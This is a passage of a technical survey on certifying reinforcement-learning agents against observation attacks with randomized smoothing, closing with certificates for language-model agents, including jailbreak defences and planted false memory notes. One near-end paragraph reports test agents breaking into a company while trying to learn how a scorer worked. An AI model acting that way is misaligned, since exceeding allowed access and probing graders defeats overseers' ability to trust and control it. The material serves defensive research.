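For robots and other systems with continuous actions, Sun and colleagues built S-PPO on proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO trains a network to output the mean and standard deviation of each action, and limits how far a single update can change the policy. PPO agents tolerated noise better than DQN agents, so S-PPO has no denoiser. During training, S-PPO runs the network on several noisy copies of each observation, takes the median of the outputs as the policy, and applies the usual PPO update to that smoothed policy. Once deployed, the agent uses the median of the action means as its action.

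For a perturbation of size ε, each coordinate of a median action is certified to stay between the Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) quantiles of the noisy outputs. At ε = σ, these are the 15.9th and 84.1st percentiles. The interval is narrow if the outputs hardly vary under noise.

The main tests used two simulated robots, the two-legged Walker and the one-legged Hopper, at σ = 0.2. Because PPO results vary widely between training runs, Sun and colleagues trained each agent 15 times and reported the median agent. The best agent overall combined S-PPO with the SA-MDP penalty. In Walker, it scored 4,566 without an attack and 4,026 under the worst of four attacks. The same penalty without smoothing scored 4,329 without an attack and 718 under the worst one, and adding noise only at test time gave almost the same scores as no smoothing. The certified median at ε = 0.01 was 1,839 with noise only at test time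 and 4,420 with S-PPO.

S-PPO without the penalty did much worse under attack, with its score falling from 4,552 to 944 in Walker. In Humanoid, a more complex simulated robot, it scored 6,956 without an attack but only 265 under the strongest one. Training under noise therefore makes good play and sizeable bounds possible, but robustness to attacks well beyond those bounds seems to depend mostly on the additional robust training.

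### When a developer turns the noise off

Some developers decide that the drawbacks of smoothing are too great and deploy the base policy without it. Ahmed (2026) did this in *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks*, where four agents have to reach their goals on a small grid without blocking each other. The agents share one PPO policy, and each observes the 5-by-5 block of squares around it. An ordinary policy brought 95.8% of agents to their goals without an attack, but only 2.5% in the worst of 21 attack settings.

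Ahmed combined adversarial training with the SA-MDP penalty, then added MACER, a penalty from image classification that applies whenever the certified radius falls below a target. The resulting policy had a success rate of 95.0% without an attack and 77.5% in the worst setting. Its average certified radius was 0.141, compared with 0.088 for the ordinary policy. But smoothing any of the policies with σ = 0.10 cut the success rate without an attack to about 65%. Ahmed therefore deployed the policy without noise and used the certificate only to check how smooth training had made the policy.

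The certificate does not cover the deployed policy, which acts on the single observation it receives, not on a vote over noisy copies. If the base policy chooses "up" for 95% of the noisy copies of an attacked observation, it can still choose "down" for the attacked observation itself, because a single point has no effect on the vote, and attackers look for such points.

A policy can have a large certified radius and still perform poorly when deployed. One policy in the study, trained to imitate a robust policy while maximising the certified radius, reached the largest average radius, 0.207. Without smoothing, however, it brought only 57.5% of agents to their goals when nobody attacked, and 0.8% in the worst attack setting. Ahmed attributes the poor clean score to the policy reaching situations for which it had no examples to imitate. Adding the penalty during ordinary training avoided this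 because the agent practised in the situations that its own actions led to.

Smoothing may still be practical for this task despite the drop to 65%. Every true observation consists of zeros and ones, so rounding each noisy number to the nearer of the two would undo noise of σ = 0.10 almost perfectly. An error requires noise of more than 5σ, which should happen in about one observation in 50,000. With rounding as a denoiser, the smoothed policy would keep its certificate and nearly all of its clean performance. Even without added noise, rounding would remove every perturbation of less than 0.5 per number. Ahmed deliberately ruled out such preprocessing to study training alone, and rounding would not work for observations that take many values, such as camera images.

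The success rates under attack are only as reliable as the attacks used to measure them. Ahmed reports that, at a budget of 0.20, a one-step attack reduced the ordinary policy's success rate to 2.5%, while a ten-step attack with five restarts left it at 72.5%. More steps normally make an attack stronger, but here the ten-step attack was not near the worst case. The trained policies may also have weaknesses that neither attack found.

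### Choosing σ

1. Decide on the budget B and the guarantee g before training. An agent that succeeds with probability p needs σ ≥ B/(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(g)). For p = 0.99 and g = 0.80, this is 0.67B.
2. Check that the planned number of episodes can support the claim. For a median or a win rate above one half, σ must be at least B/2.75 with 1,000 episodes and B/3.43 with 10,000.
3. Set a minimum acceptable clean performance, measured with the noise on, and compare it with that of the best agent without noise.
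4. Train a separate agent or denoiser for each candidate σ, with several training runs if the results vary.
5. Compare the candidates by their bounds at B, using enough validation episodes to tell a 97% win rate from a 99.5% one.
6. If no candidate passes, improve the agent's play under noise, for example with a denoiser or a simpler observation, or settle for a smaller budget.
7. Compute the final certificate from fresh episodes, and deploy the same policy with the same σ and the same number of noisy copies.

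## How large the bounds are in Atari games

Kumar et al. and Wu et al. both computed bounds for Pong and Freeway, but Kumar et al. use a perturbation budget for the whole episode, while Wu et al. use one for each step. Converting both into changes in pixel brightness makes the results comparable and shows that most of the certified perturbations are small.

### Budgets in brightness levels

One brightness level of an 8-bit image is 1/255 on a scale from 0 to 1, so changing every pixel of an 84-by-84 frame by one level uses an l2 budget of 84/255 ≈ 0.33. Doing this in every frame multiplies the total by the square root of the number of frames.

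| Attack | l2 size |
|---|---|
| One pixel from black to white, once | 1 |
| Every pixel by one level, in one frame | 0.33 |
| The same in 100 frames (a typical round of Pong) | 3.3 |
| The same in 250 frames (Freeway in Kumar and colleagues' version) | 5.2 |
| The same in 500 frames (the episodes of Wu and colleagues) | 7.4 |
| The same in 2,500 frames | 16.5 |

Wu and colleagues rescale pixels to lie between 0 and 1, so these figures apply directly. Kumar and colleagues do not state their scale, but they almost certainly use the same one. Their simulated attack moves in steps of length 0.01 and may take up to 2B/0.01 steps for each action it tries to cause. On a scale from 0 to 255, changing every pixel in a frame by one level has size 84, and setting B to 84 would allow 16,800 steps per action. An attacked round of Pong took them about a second, which is too short for that many steps.

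Reward bounds based on sampled episodes all fall far short of covering a one-level change to every frame. For example, if an agent wins 99% of Pong rounds without an attack, guaranteeing that it still wins half of them at B = 3.3 requires σ = 3.3/2.33 ≈ 1.4, which is more than the whole range from black to white. The Pong agents of Sun and colleagues already lost points at σ = 0.15.

With σ = 0.1, the same guarantee holds up to B = 0.23. An attacker with this budget can change every pixel by 0.07 levels in each of 100 frames, every pixel by 0.7 levels in one frame, or a single pixel by 59 levels in one frame.

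### Certified means in short games

Kumar and colleagues ran experiments on one-round Pong, Freeway on its hard setting with a limit of 250 steps, Cartpole, and Mountain Car, in which the agent drives an underpowered car out of a valley. The Mountain Car agent observes the car's position and velocity and chooses a continuous acceleration. The original task penalizes fuel use, but they removed this penalty, so the return is 1 if the car gets out within 999 steps and 0 otherwise. For each task and noise level, they certified the mean return at 95% confidence from 10,000 episodes.

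They compared these bounds with the returns that undefended agents, trained and run without noise, earned under a simulated attack. For the three tasks with discrete actions, the attack works as follows.

1. Use the network's Q-values for the clean observation to list the actions that are worse than the best one by at least a set threshold.
2. For each of these, look for a perturbation that makes the agent take it, and stop searching as soon as the agent's choice changes.
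3. Use the perturbation that causes the worst action the remaining budget can pay for. If there is none, leave the observation alone and save the budget.

The threshold keeps the attacker from using its budget on steps where the action hardly matters. Kumar and colleagues tried several thresholds and reported the most damaging one at each budget. They averaged over 1,000 episodes, or 250 in Mountain Car.

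In Pong and Cartpole, the smoothed agent's certified mean reward was higher than the undefended agent's measured mean reward under attack. The smoothed agent is therefore guaranteed a higher mean reward against every attack within the budget than the undefended agent got against the one tested. Kumar and colleagues call such a certificate non-vacuous. They do not claim this for Freeway or Mountain Car.

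This is a good result for a guarantee, but the baseline is fairly weak. Ordinary DQN agents lose most of their reward under small attacks, so a modest guaranteed win rate is enough to beat them. Robustly trained agents, such as those of Zhang and colleagues, would be harder to beat.

A second Cartpole experiment shows how much the comparison depends on the undefended agent. In the main experiment, the agent receives the last five observations, or 20 numbers, although the latest four numbers describe the state completely. Kumar and colleagues also trained an agent on those four numbers alone, and the attack did much less damage to it. They suggest that the extra inputs made the first network more complex and so more vulnerable. The smoothed agents passed the test in both experiments, but the test was easier to pass with five observations.

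### What 10,000 episodes can certify

Even an agent that played perfectly would not get high bounds at large budgets, because 10,000 episodes cannot rule out rare failures. The next table gives the highest bounds that Kumar and colleagues' methods could produce for any agent, calculated by assuming the best possible result in all 10,000 episodes.

| Episode budget | Win rate in one-round Pong or Mountain Car | Mean return in Cartpole (best 200) | Mean score in full Pong (best 21, worst −21) |
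|---|---|---|---|
| B = σ | 99% | 197 | 16.2 |
| B = 2σ | 92% | 175 | 3.5 |
| B = 3σ | 67% | 112 | −12.0 |
| B = 4σ | 29% | 39 | −19.5 |

Real agents fail more often, particularly at high noise, so their bounds are lower. Changing every pixel of one frame by one intensity level requires a budget of B = 0.33. For one-round Pong, σ would have to be at least about 0.1 to get any guarantee above one half at that budget.

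### The attack on smoothed agents

Kumar and colleagues attacked their smoothed agents by averaging over 128 noise vectors, and the agents lost far less reward than the certificates allow. They give two possible reasons for this but do not choose between them.

The certificate may be loose for these games because it covers the worst case, in which an attacker can make every kind of failure more common. In Pong, some rounds are probably lost for reasons that an attacker may be unable to make more common, such as a randomly repeated action at a bad moment.

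The attack may also be weak. It targets the average Q-values, but the agent acts on a single noisy observation. The stopping rule probably makes this worse. The attack stops as soon as the preferred action changes, which is enough against an undefended agent because that agent will then take the new action. But the average Q-values of the two actions are about equal at that point, so a smoothed agent may still take the good action about half the time. The attack also uses the same 128 noise vectors throughout its search, so it can find a perturbation that works for those vectors and fails for others.

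Sun and colleagues later did much more damage to their own smoothed agents by drawing fresh noise at each step of the search. At least part of the gap is therefore probably due to a weak attack, but this result does not show that any attack can reach the bound.

### A full match of Pong

The method failed for full games of Pong, where the smoothed agent's certified mean was no longer above the undefended agent's mean under attack. The table above suggests that this is because even a perfect agent has a low bound in full games. An agent that won all 10,000 games 21–0 would have a certified mean of only 3.5 at B = 2σ, while a perfect agent in one-round Pong would have a guaranteed win rate of 92% at the same budget.

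Kumar and colleagues attribute the size of the bounds to the theorem's worst case, in which a single perturbation can ruin all later rewards. In a real match, the attacker has to perturb the observations again in each round, so the perturbation budget needed grows with the square root of the number of rounds.

A hypothetical match shows how much this weakens the guarantee. Suppose a match has 25 independent rounds and the agent wins each with probability 0.97, for an average of 24.3 wins. If the attacker has B = 2σ for the whole match and each round is as bad for the agent as the theorem allows, the most damaging plan is to spread the budget evenly, which leaves an average of 23.3 wins. The theorem does not use the independence of the rounds, so it would guarantee an average of only 22.1 wins even if the defender knew the exact distribution of match scores. With DKW limits from 10,000 matches,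 the guarantee drops to 13.3.

Most of the loss at this budget therefore comes from sampling. The DKW limits allow for 1.4% of matches being total defeats that did not appear in the sample, and the theorem assumes that the attacker can make these defeats common. Separate Clopper-Pearson limits for each number of wins, with α divided by 25, are tighter for rare events and would raise the guarantee to about 20. Kumar and colleagues used DKW for full Pong, so Clopper-Pearson limits might have given them a noticeably better bound from the same episodes.

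Running more episodes is not a practical way to obtain useful guarantees at much larger budgets. The attacker needs a total budget of B = 10σ for the match to do as much damage in every round as a budget of 2σ does in one. A guarantee above one half at 10σ would require about 4 × 10²³ episodes, all of them successful.

A defender could instead certify each round separately and add up the guarantees. This would require a lower bound on the probability of winning a round from every possible starting position, including those an attacker caused in the previous round.

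### Longer episodes and the per-step budget

The same square root appears when the attacker has a per-step budget. At a fixed noise level, a guarantee up to episode budget B covers a per-step budget of only B/√H, where H is the number of steps in the episode. For the agent that wins 99% of its games at σ = 0.1, a win rate of one half is guaranteed against a change to every pixel of every frame of 0.07 levels if an episode has 100 steps, 0.03 levels if it has 500, and 0.014 levels if it has 2,500.

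In some tasks this reflects a real danger, because many small pushes in the same direction can add up. A robot that drifts slightly left at every step may end up far off course. In a game made of separate rounds, the bound is mostly too pessimistic.

Certified radii for single actions do not shrink in this way, since each depends on only one observation.

### Certified radii in Freeway and Pong

Wu and colleagues compared six DQN agents in each of the two games. One trained normally, one trained on slightly noisy frames, and one trained on frames half of which were attacked. Two used the SA-MDP penalty, computed from a bound on the network for one and from simulated attacks for the other. The sixth used RADIAL. For CartPole and the simulated motorway they added three more methods, including CARRL. They measured radii at each of 500 steps and averaged them over ten episodes.

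In Freeway, the radii depended heavily on the training method. The first three agents had small radii, and more smoothing noise did not help them. Wu and colleagues put the best σ at about 0.1 for the ordinary agent and the one trained on noisy frames. The RADIAL agent had the largest radii at every noise level up to σ = 1.0, where its radius reached 1.6. The two SA-MDP agents continued to improve up to σ = 4.0 and reached radii above 2.0.

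If the network receives a single 84-by-84 frame, a radius of 1.6 covers a change of 4.9 levels to every pixel, and a radius of 2.0 covers 6.1 levels. With four stacked frames, these figures halve. Wu and colleagues describe the games' pictures as 210 by 160 pixels in three colours. If a network received these pictures at full size, a radius of 1.6 would cover only 1.3 levels. Even so, perturbations with these radii are much larger than any that the reward bounds of Kumar and colleagues can cover at ordinary noise levels.

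The radius of 1.6 at σ = 1.0 is surprisingly large. With 10,000 noisy copies, the formula gives this radius only if the average values of the best and second-best actions differ by at least 84% of the range of Q-values. One step in Freeway can hardly change the future score that much. Perhaps the heavy noise pushes the network's outputs far outside the range recorded beforehand, so that clipping sets one action's value to the maximum and the others to the minimum. The agent would then almost always take the same action, whatever the picture showed.

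The evidence is mixed on whether the RADIAL agent ignores the game's pictures at high noise levels. Its clean score did not fall at those levels, whereas an agent that only walks forward would probably score noticeably less than a good one. A simple test would be to replace the pictures with blank ones, add the usual noise, and see whether the score changes. If it did not, the large radius would be correct but a poor measure of how well the agent copes with perturbed pictures.

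In Pong, noise with σ between 0.01 and 0.03 suited nearly all the agents. With 10,000 noisy copies, the radius cannot exceed about 2.25σ. At σ = 0.03 that is about 0.07, equivalent to changing every pixel of one frame by 0.2 intensity levels. The agent trained with the SA-MDP penalty computed from a bound had the largest radii.

All six Pong agents showed the periodic pattern described earlier. In the two rallies that Wu and colleagues illustrate, each cycle took about 80 frames and ended with the agent scoring a point. They propose using the radii to find vulnerable states and concentrating robust training on those states. This approach would need some care, because the states with the smallest radii in Pong are mostly those where a wrong action does little harm.

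The low noise levels in Pong are partly due to how Wu and colleagues trained the agents. The agent trained on noisy frames was trained with σ = 0.005, the value that gave the best results under simulated attacks without smoothing. In most of the tests, the smoothing noise was stronger than any noise the six agents had been trained with. Sun and colleagues trained for the noise level they used and got a score of 20.4 out of 21 in Pong at σ = 0.1. Wu and colleagues' Pong results therefore show what smoothing does for existing agents and probably understate what it can do for agents trained for it.

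### Median and minimum scores

Wu and colleagues also bounded the scores of the same agents, concentrating on the median and the minimum.

| Certificate | Best in Freeway | Best in Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of a single action | RADIAL, up to σ = 1.0 | SA-MDP, penalty from a bound |
| Median score over 500 steps | RADIAL | Both SA-MDP agents, at different σ |
| Minimum score over 200 steps | RADIAL, then SA-MDP with the penalty from a bound | SA-MDP, penalty from a bound |

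These rankings compare individual networks, and another training run might change the order. For four of the six methods, Wu and colleagues used networks published by the methods' developers. The agreement between the three certificates is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests would be, because all three depend on how the same networks behave under Gaussian noise.

For the three robust agents in Freeway, the certified median hardly fell when σ and ε increased together. The number of episodes still limits ε to about 0.15σ. At σ = 1.0, this limit is equivalent to changing every pixel of one frame by half a brightness level. In Pong at σ = 0.03, the limit is 0.0046, or about a seventieth of a level per pixel.

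The search for the minimum score certified larger perturbations in Freeway. With σ = 0.75, the RADIAL agent was guaranteed to score at least 2 points at ε = 1.2, subject to the problems with the confidence level described earlier. This budget allows every pixel of an 84-by-84 frame to change by 3.6 levels at each of the 200 steps. The budget for the whole episode is 1.2 × √200 ≈ 17, about five times the budget for a one-level change in 100 frames.

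More noise did not always help. At ε = 1.2, the same agent's certified minimum was 1 point with σ = 1.0. At ε = 1.5, it was 1 point with σ = 1.5 and 0 with σ = 4.0. For very small attacks, low noise was better. At ε = 0.001, the agent trained with the SA-MDP penalty computed from a bound had a certified minimum of 3 points with σ = 0.005 and 1 point with the larger noise levels. In Pong, the search gave a bound above zero only for small σ and small ε.

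Over a wide range of ε, the minimum score found by the search equalled the score under a simulated attack. Where the two are equal, the bound for that starting state cannot be improved, because the attack has already produced the lowest score the bound allows. Exact agreement is more likely here than in most games, though, because the scores are whole numbers and often very small.

Agents with the same score under attack sometimes had very different certified bounds. Either the lower bounds were loose or the attack had missed a weakness, and it is impossible to tell which from the scores alone.

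The ranking changed again in the other two tasks. In CartPole, where the observation is only four numbers, ordinary training coped well with noise, and CARRL had an advantage at higher noise levels. On the motorway, CARRL did best at low noise levels, and RADIAL gave the best reward bounds at high ones. For these two methods, there were clear gaps between the motorway bounds and the scores under attack. Wu and colleagues conclude that there is room for stronger attacks, tighter bounds or both.

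### The largest published certificates

The next table compares the main Atari results, assuming 84-by-84 frames and pixel values between 0 and 1. The per-pixel column shows how much each pixel can change if the attacker spreads the budget evenly over one frame at each step. The entries for Kumar and colleagues and for Wu and colleagues' Pong radii are upper limits calculated from the formulas.

| Year | Work | Game | What is certified | Budget | Levels per pixel | Result |
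|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Zhang and colleagues | Pong | Each action, without smoothing | 1/255 per pixel at each step | 1 | Every tested action stays the same |
| 2021 | Kumar and colleagues | One-round Pong, 100 steps | Mean | B = 0.2 at σ = 0.1 | 0.06 | At most a 92% win rate |
| 2021 | Wu and colleagues | Pong | Each action | At most 0.07 at σ = 0.03 | At most 0.2 | Action stays the same |
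| 2021 | Wu and colleagues | Freeway | Each action | 1.6 (RADIAL), above 2.0 (SA-MDP) | 4.9, above 6.1 | Action stays the same |
| 2021 | Wu and colleagues | Freeway, 200 steps | Minimum from one starting state | ε = 1.2 | 3.6 | At least 2 points |
| 2024 | Sun and colleagues | Pong and Freeway, 2,500 steps | Median | ε = 0.005 | 0.015 | 18 and 28 points |

The differences between the rows come mostly from the type of claim. Action certificates and the search cover changes of several levels in Freeway, while bounds on the mean or median cover only a small fraction of a level. The mean and median bounds also hold in random environments and against an attacker who concentrates an episode budget on a few important frames.

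No result from 2025 or 2026 appears to certify a larger observation perturbation in an Atari game. *CAMP in the Odyssey* comes closest to addressing the problem. It notes that certified returns quickly drop to zero as the perturbation budget grows, and trains DQN agents specifically for larger certified radii. One network learns the Q-values in the usual way, and a second learns to imitate its actions, with an additional loss that rewards large radii. The paper reports certified mean returns up to twice those of earlier training methods.

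However, doubling a certified return extends the budget only moderately. In a win-or-lose game, raising the guaranteed win rate from 20% to 40% extends the budget by 0.59σ, and raising it from 1% to 2% extends it by 0.27σ. Better training also cannot overcome the limits set by the number of episodes.

Other recent work certifies something different or considers a different attack. In 2023, Mu and colleagues reported higher bounds for Freeway than Kumar and colleagues had, though part of that advantage may come from how they handled sampling. Li and colleagues certified risk-averse scores in 2026, but for classic control tasks and machine replacement rather than Atari games. *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives reward bounds for Freeway and Breakout against an attacker who tampers with the training data. The attacker's budget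 is measured in altered training records, which cannot be converted into pixel changes.

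## What the guarantees say about safe behaviour

Suppose a Pong agent has a guaranteed win rate of 80% at a perturbation budget of B = σ. Unless the defender drew an unlucky sample of episodes, no attack on the observations within this budget can push the long-run win rate below 80% in the simulator the defender sampled from. The guarantee covers attacks that nobody has invented yet, as well as a dirty lens or a faulty sensor, as long as the total change stays within the budget. But people who want a safe agent usually want more than a bound on its return in a simulator.

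### Stable but wrong actions

A certified radius protects whatever action the agent takes, good or bad. Cullen and colleagues add that a deployed system cannot detect whether somebody has altered the picture it receives. If somebody has, the system computes its certificate around the altered picture. A smoothed agent facing the attack by Huang and colleagues, which added a fake ball to a Pong frame, might move towards the fake ball and report a large radius for that move.

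The radius is still useful if the defender knows a limit on how much the attacker can change the picture. If that limit is smaller than the radius around the received picture, the original picture also lies within the radius, so the agent would have taken the same action without the attack. A fake ball is probably too large a change for this argument, but an operator cannot tell that from the radius, and so should not treat a large radius as a sign that nobody is tampering.

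Bounds on the return largely avoid this problem, because the simulator scores each episode by what really happened in the game. A policy that reliably makes bad moves gets a low return and therefore a low bound.

### Rare disasters

A policy can meet a certified lower bound on its mean return and still occasionally cause a disaster. Suppose a delivery robot earns 10 points for a fast delivery, 8 for a slow one and 0 if it hits someone. If its mean return under attack is certified to be at least 8, the robot might deliver slowly on every trip, or it might deliver fast on four trips out of five and hit someone on the fifth.

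The designer could penalize collisions much more heavily. If a trip with a collision scores −990, a certified mean of 8 limits collisions to 0.2% of trips. However, such a mean is very hard to certify. Even if the robot makes 10,000 fast deliveries without a collision, the DKW limits allow collisions on 1.36% of trips, so the lower bound on the mean is −3.6 before any attack. At B = σ, this bound falls to about −103, which allows collisions on up to 11% of trips.

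The risk-sensitive bound of Li and colleagues gives bad episodes more weight, but it too works only if the designer gave those episodes a low reward.

### Attacks that raise the reward

Some harms do not lower the reward. Many safety-minded designers therefore keep two scores, a reward for doing the task and a cost for breaking safety rules. They train the agent to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average cost below a limit. Liu, Guo and colleagues attacked such agents in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022).

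In the Car-Run task, a simulated car earns reward for driving fast between two boundaries and incurs a cost when it crosses a boundary or exceeds a speed limit. By definition, any policy that earns more reward than the best rule-abiding policy must break the rules. An attacker can therefore cause violations by making the agent earn more reward. At each step, the attack looks for the perturbation that leads to the action with the highest estimated future reward in the true state.

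The table shows results for agents without robust training. The first number in each pair is the average without an attack, and the second is the average under this attack.

| Task | Largest change to each input | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.05 | 561 / 625 | 0.2 / 184 |
| Drone-Run | 0.025 | 346 / 359 | 0 / 79 |
| Ant-Run | 0.025 | 703 / 714 | 1.3 / 121 |
| Car-Circle | 0.05 | 447 / 296 | 1.3 / 89 |
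| Drone-Circle | 0.025 | 707 / 122 | 4.6 / 20 |
| Ant-Circle | 0.025 | 187 / 232 | 4.5 / 81 |

In four of the six tasks, the reward stayed about the same or rose while the cost increased sharply. In the other two, Car-Circle and Drone-Circle, the reward fell so much that anyone monitoring it would have noticed the attack. These agents did not use smoothing, so the results don't show how much smoothing would help. But a lower bound on the reward cannot rule out an attack that raises the reward, so a car with a high certified return could still break the speed limit on every run.

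Ordinary robustness tests can miss this weakness. An attack that tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible lowered the reward but caused few violations. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest that a poorly performing agent may stay away from the dangerous areas where the reward is high. Training with the SA-MDP penalty reduced the cost under the reward-raising attack from 184 to 12 in Car-Run, but made no difference in Ant-Run. Training directly against attacks on safety kept the cost below 0.1 in Car-Run and below 6 in Ant-Run, but those agents earned 10% to 15% less reward without an attack.

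Liu, Guo and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the cost under attack, based on how quickly the policy's action probabilities change with the observation. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, this limit becomes vacuous once an attack can shift the action probabilities by about a quarter of a percentage point per step. For a σ-randomized policy, this happens at a per-step budget of only about 0.006σ.

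### Certifying that no collision happens

Counting collisions is a better way to bound harm than counting points, since the theorem of Kumar and colleagues covers any yes-or-no event in an episode. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) describes the earlier smoothing methods as limited to certifying actions or rewards. That is fair for the published experiments, but the theorem also covers safety.

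The defender defines a collision in terms of the simulator's true state and computes an upper confidence limit q on the collision rate without an attack. By the upper-bound form of the theorem, the rate under attack is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + B/σ).

If the delivery robot makes 10,000 trips without a collision, q is 0.03%. At B = σ, the theorem then guarantees a collision rate of at most 0.75%, compared with 11% from the bound on the mean with the same data.

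Very low collision rates are expensive to certify. To guarantee at most 1 collision in 10,000 trips at B = σ, the defender needs

Φ⁻¹(q) ≤ Φ⁻¹(0.0001) − 1 ≈ −4.72,

so q must be at most about 1.2 in a million. Establishing this at 95% confidence takes roughly 3/q ≈ 2.5 million trips without a single collision. The next table gives the number of collision-free episodes needed for other guarantees.

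| Guaranteed collision rate | B = 0.5σ | B = σ | B = 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,300 | 6,800 | 390,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 18,000 | 140,000 | 17 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 240,000 | 2.5 million | 560 million |

Running 2.5 million episodes at the speed of Kumar and colleagues' Pong experiments would take about 11 to 14 days on one graphics card. This is feasible, and using more cards would take less time. A real robot that needs a minute per episode would take almost five years.

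Building an agent that can complete 2.5 million trips without a collision is the harder part. An agent that collides on exactly 1.2 trips in a million has only a 5% chance of doing so. For a 90% chance, an agent's true collision rate has to be about 1 in 24 million trips with the smoothing noise on.

The guarantee applies to each episode separately, so if attackers target 10,000 trips with the full budget for each, the chance of at least one collision can still be as high as 63%. A robot that never leaves its charging station would satisfy a guarantee against collisions, so the defender should also certify a useful event, such as "delivers the parcel without hitting anyone".

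### Ruling out every collision

Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik certify that an attacked agent never reaches an unsafe state. They split the driving policy into one network that estimates the positions of other vehicles from the picture and another that chooses an action based on those estimates. For a given per-step budget, their method computes which positions the first network could output under attack, and then which actions the second could choose.

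Their algorithm, TASC, follows these actions through a tree, as CROP-LoRE does, but looks for unsafe states instead of low returns. It raises the budget in small steps and reports the largest budget at which it found no unsafe state. When the budget limits the change to each pixel, TASC can use bounds on the networks instead of noise, so the certificate has no sampling error. For l2 budgets, it uses median smoothing.

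The tests of TASC used simulated roads, where an unsafe state meant a collision or coming within one unit of another vehicle. Agents without adversarial training, or with the standard kind, got no useful certificate. The most consistent method penalised both bad actions under attack and errors in the estimated positions.

The paper reports that TASC explored less than 0.01% of the full tree for episodes of ten steps. The search had a cap of 500 nodes. With five possible actions, as in the simulator's standard version, the full tree has over ten million nodes, so the cap alone guarantees a share that small. The more informative result is that few searches reached the cap.

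The longest certificates cover 15 steps in a deterministic simulator from a known starting state. A car can be safe at step 15 but already going too fast to avoid a crash at step 16. For longer journeys or random traffic, sampled event certificates are more practical, though they allow a small collision rate.

### Harms outside the threat model

Every guarantee so far assumes that the attacker can change only observations, and only by a limited amount. If another driver brakes suddenly, for example, the true state of the road changes, and the attack budget does not limit that change. Kumar and colleagues mention earlier attacks of this type, where the attacker acts in the environment instead of altering the victim's observations. A certificate covers another driver's behaviour only to the extent that the sampled episodes included it.

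Some physical changes to a scene also far exceed the certified budgets. If a white bar ten pixels tall moves sideways by one pixel on a black background, 20 pixels change completely, and the l2 size of the change is √20 ≈ 4.5. Certified budgets for the mean return in Atari games are well below 1. A slight accidental knock to the camera can therefore exceed the budget.

The simulator may also differ from the real world. Suppose the defender has certified at most 1 collision in 10,000 trips at B = σ, but one real trip in 1,000 goes differently from its simulated version. The real collision rate without an attack could then be about 0.1%, and the theorem would guarantee only that the rate under attack is at most 1.8%. A guarantee about very rare events therefore needs an extremely accurate simulator or a very large number of real trips.

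Finally, an agent with accurate observations can still cause harm if it pursues the wrong goal. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into the AI company Hugging Face for reasons unrelated to perturbed observations. The evaluation organisation METR reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked.

### Does certified robustness imply security?

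Cullen and colleagues argue in a position paper that certified robustness does not yet imply security. They accept the theorems but object to how researchers present them. They warn that a user who hears that a system has a "guarantee" may conclude that it needs no other protection, and that certificates may then provide more "security theater" than security.

They also argue that certificates can help attackers. A published radius shows how far an attacker must move an input to have any chance of changing the output, so they recommend giving certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. For agents, an attacker could use a record of radii over an episode to find the steps where a small perturbation might work. This could make attacks beyond the certified budget easier, but it does not invalidate the guarantee, which already assumes that the attacker knows the policy. Anyone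 with a copy of the network can compute the radii anyway.

Another complaint is that certification code is still research code. Cullen and colleagues point to differential privacy, where researchers found that rounding errors in computer arithmetic could break guarantees that had been correctly proved, and where a shared, openly checked software library now exists. Reinforcement learning would benefit from a similar library, because several published reward bounds are too high for the number of episodes used to compute them, even though the theorems are correct.

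Cullen and colleagues also consider two replies from defenders of certification. The first is that a partial improvement in security is still an improvement. The second is that researchers currently develop these methods for technical users, who can understand the limits, and that broader use can come later. Cullen and colleagues answer that a false sense of security may draw effort away from other protections, and that non-technical managers will eventually rely on the claims.

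The first reply seems right about the mathematics. A correct bound excludes a class of attacks, and knowing this does no harm by itself. The paper does not measure whether a certificate makes people careless, but its advice is easy to follow. A developer can state the budget in brightness levels, name the event and the simulator, and avoid calling the agent "secure".

### Language-model agents

An agent built on a language model also acts over many steps, and an attacker may control some of the text it reads. No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to use smoothing to certify such an agent's whole sequence of actions, and most certificates cover a single input. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) improves the certificate for SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in copies of a prompt, and treats attacks spread over several turns as a separate threat. *Randomized Smoothing Meets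 Vision-Language Models* (2025) certifies whether a response is harmful, or which action it selects from a fixed list. It notes that classical smoothing needs tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy samples per input, which is impractical for large models that control robots. *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing* (2025) smooths the messages between agents and each agent's own decisions.

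*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) is the closest attempt at a longer guarantee. It bounds the probability that a chatbot stays safe for k turns. If each turn is safe with probability at least p whatever has happened before, the whole conversation is safe with probability at least pᵏ. For p = 0.95, this bound is 60% after 10 turns and 8% after 50.

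They claim to improve on this with a property called safety persistence. A system has it if, from every safe state and under every allowed attack, the next state is safe and keeps a given share of its safety margin with probability at least β. They prove a bound of βᵏ, which is better than pᵏ if β is larger than p. But by their own definitions β cannot be larger than p, because a state that is safe and keeps its margin is also safe. The main numerical example for their second method, which sorts conversations into clusters, has a similar problem. It assumes that each turn is safe with probability at least 0.98 in every cluster, yet sets p to 0.9. With p = 0.98, the simple bound for 20 turns is 67%, compared with 24% from the new method.

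The formal guarantee also covers only small edits to the characters of a message, with at most five edits in the main experiments. It doesn't cover attackers who gradually steer a conversation, because they write entirely new messages. The paper reports that models stayed safe more often than the guaranteed minimum under a simulated attack of this kind, but that result is outside the guarantee.

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) addresses altered memory, which policy smoothing does not cover. The agent stores notes from earlier conversations and looks up relevant ones to answer a question. An attacker who is a legitimate user may have planted false notes. The defence retrieves 20 notes, answers the question five times using a random five of them each time, and returns an answer that agrees with the majority verdict. A single planted note enters each draw with probability 1/4, so it appears in at least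 three of the five draws with probability 10.4%, which is the certified limit on malicious answers. In tests, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time.

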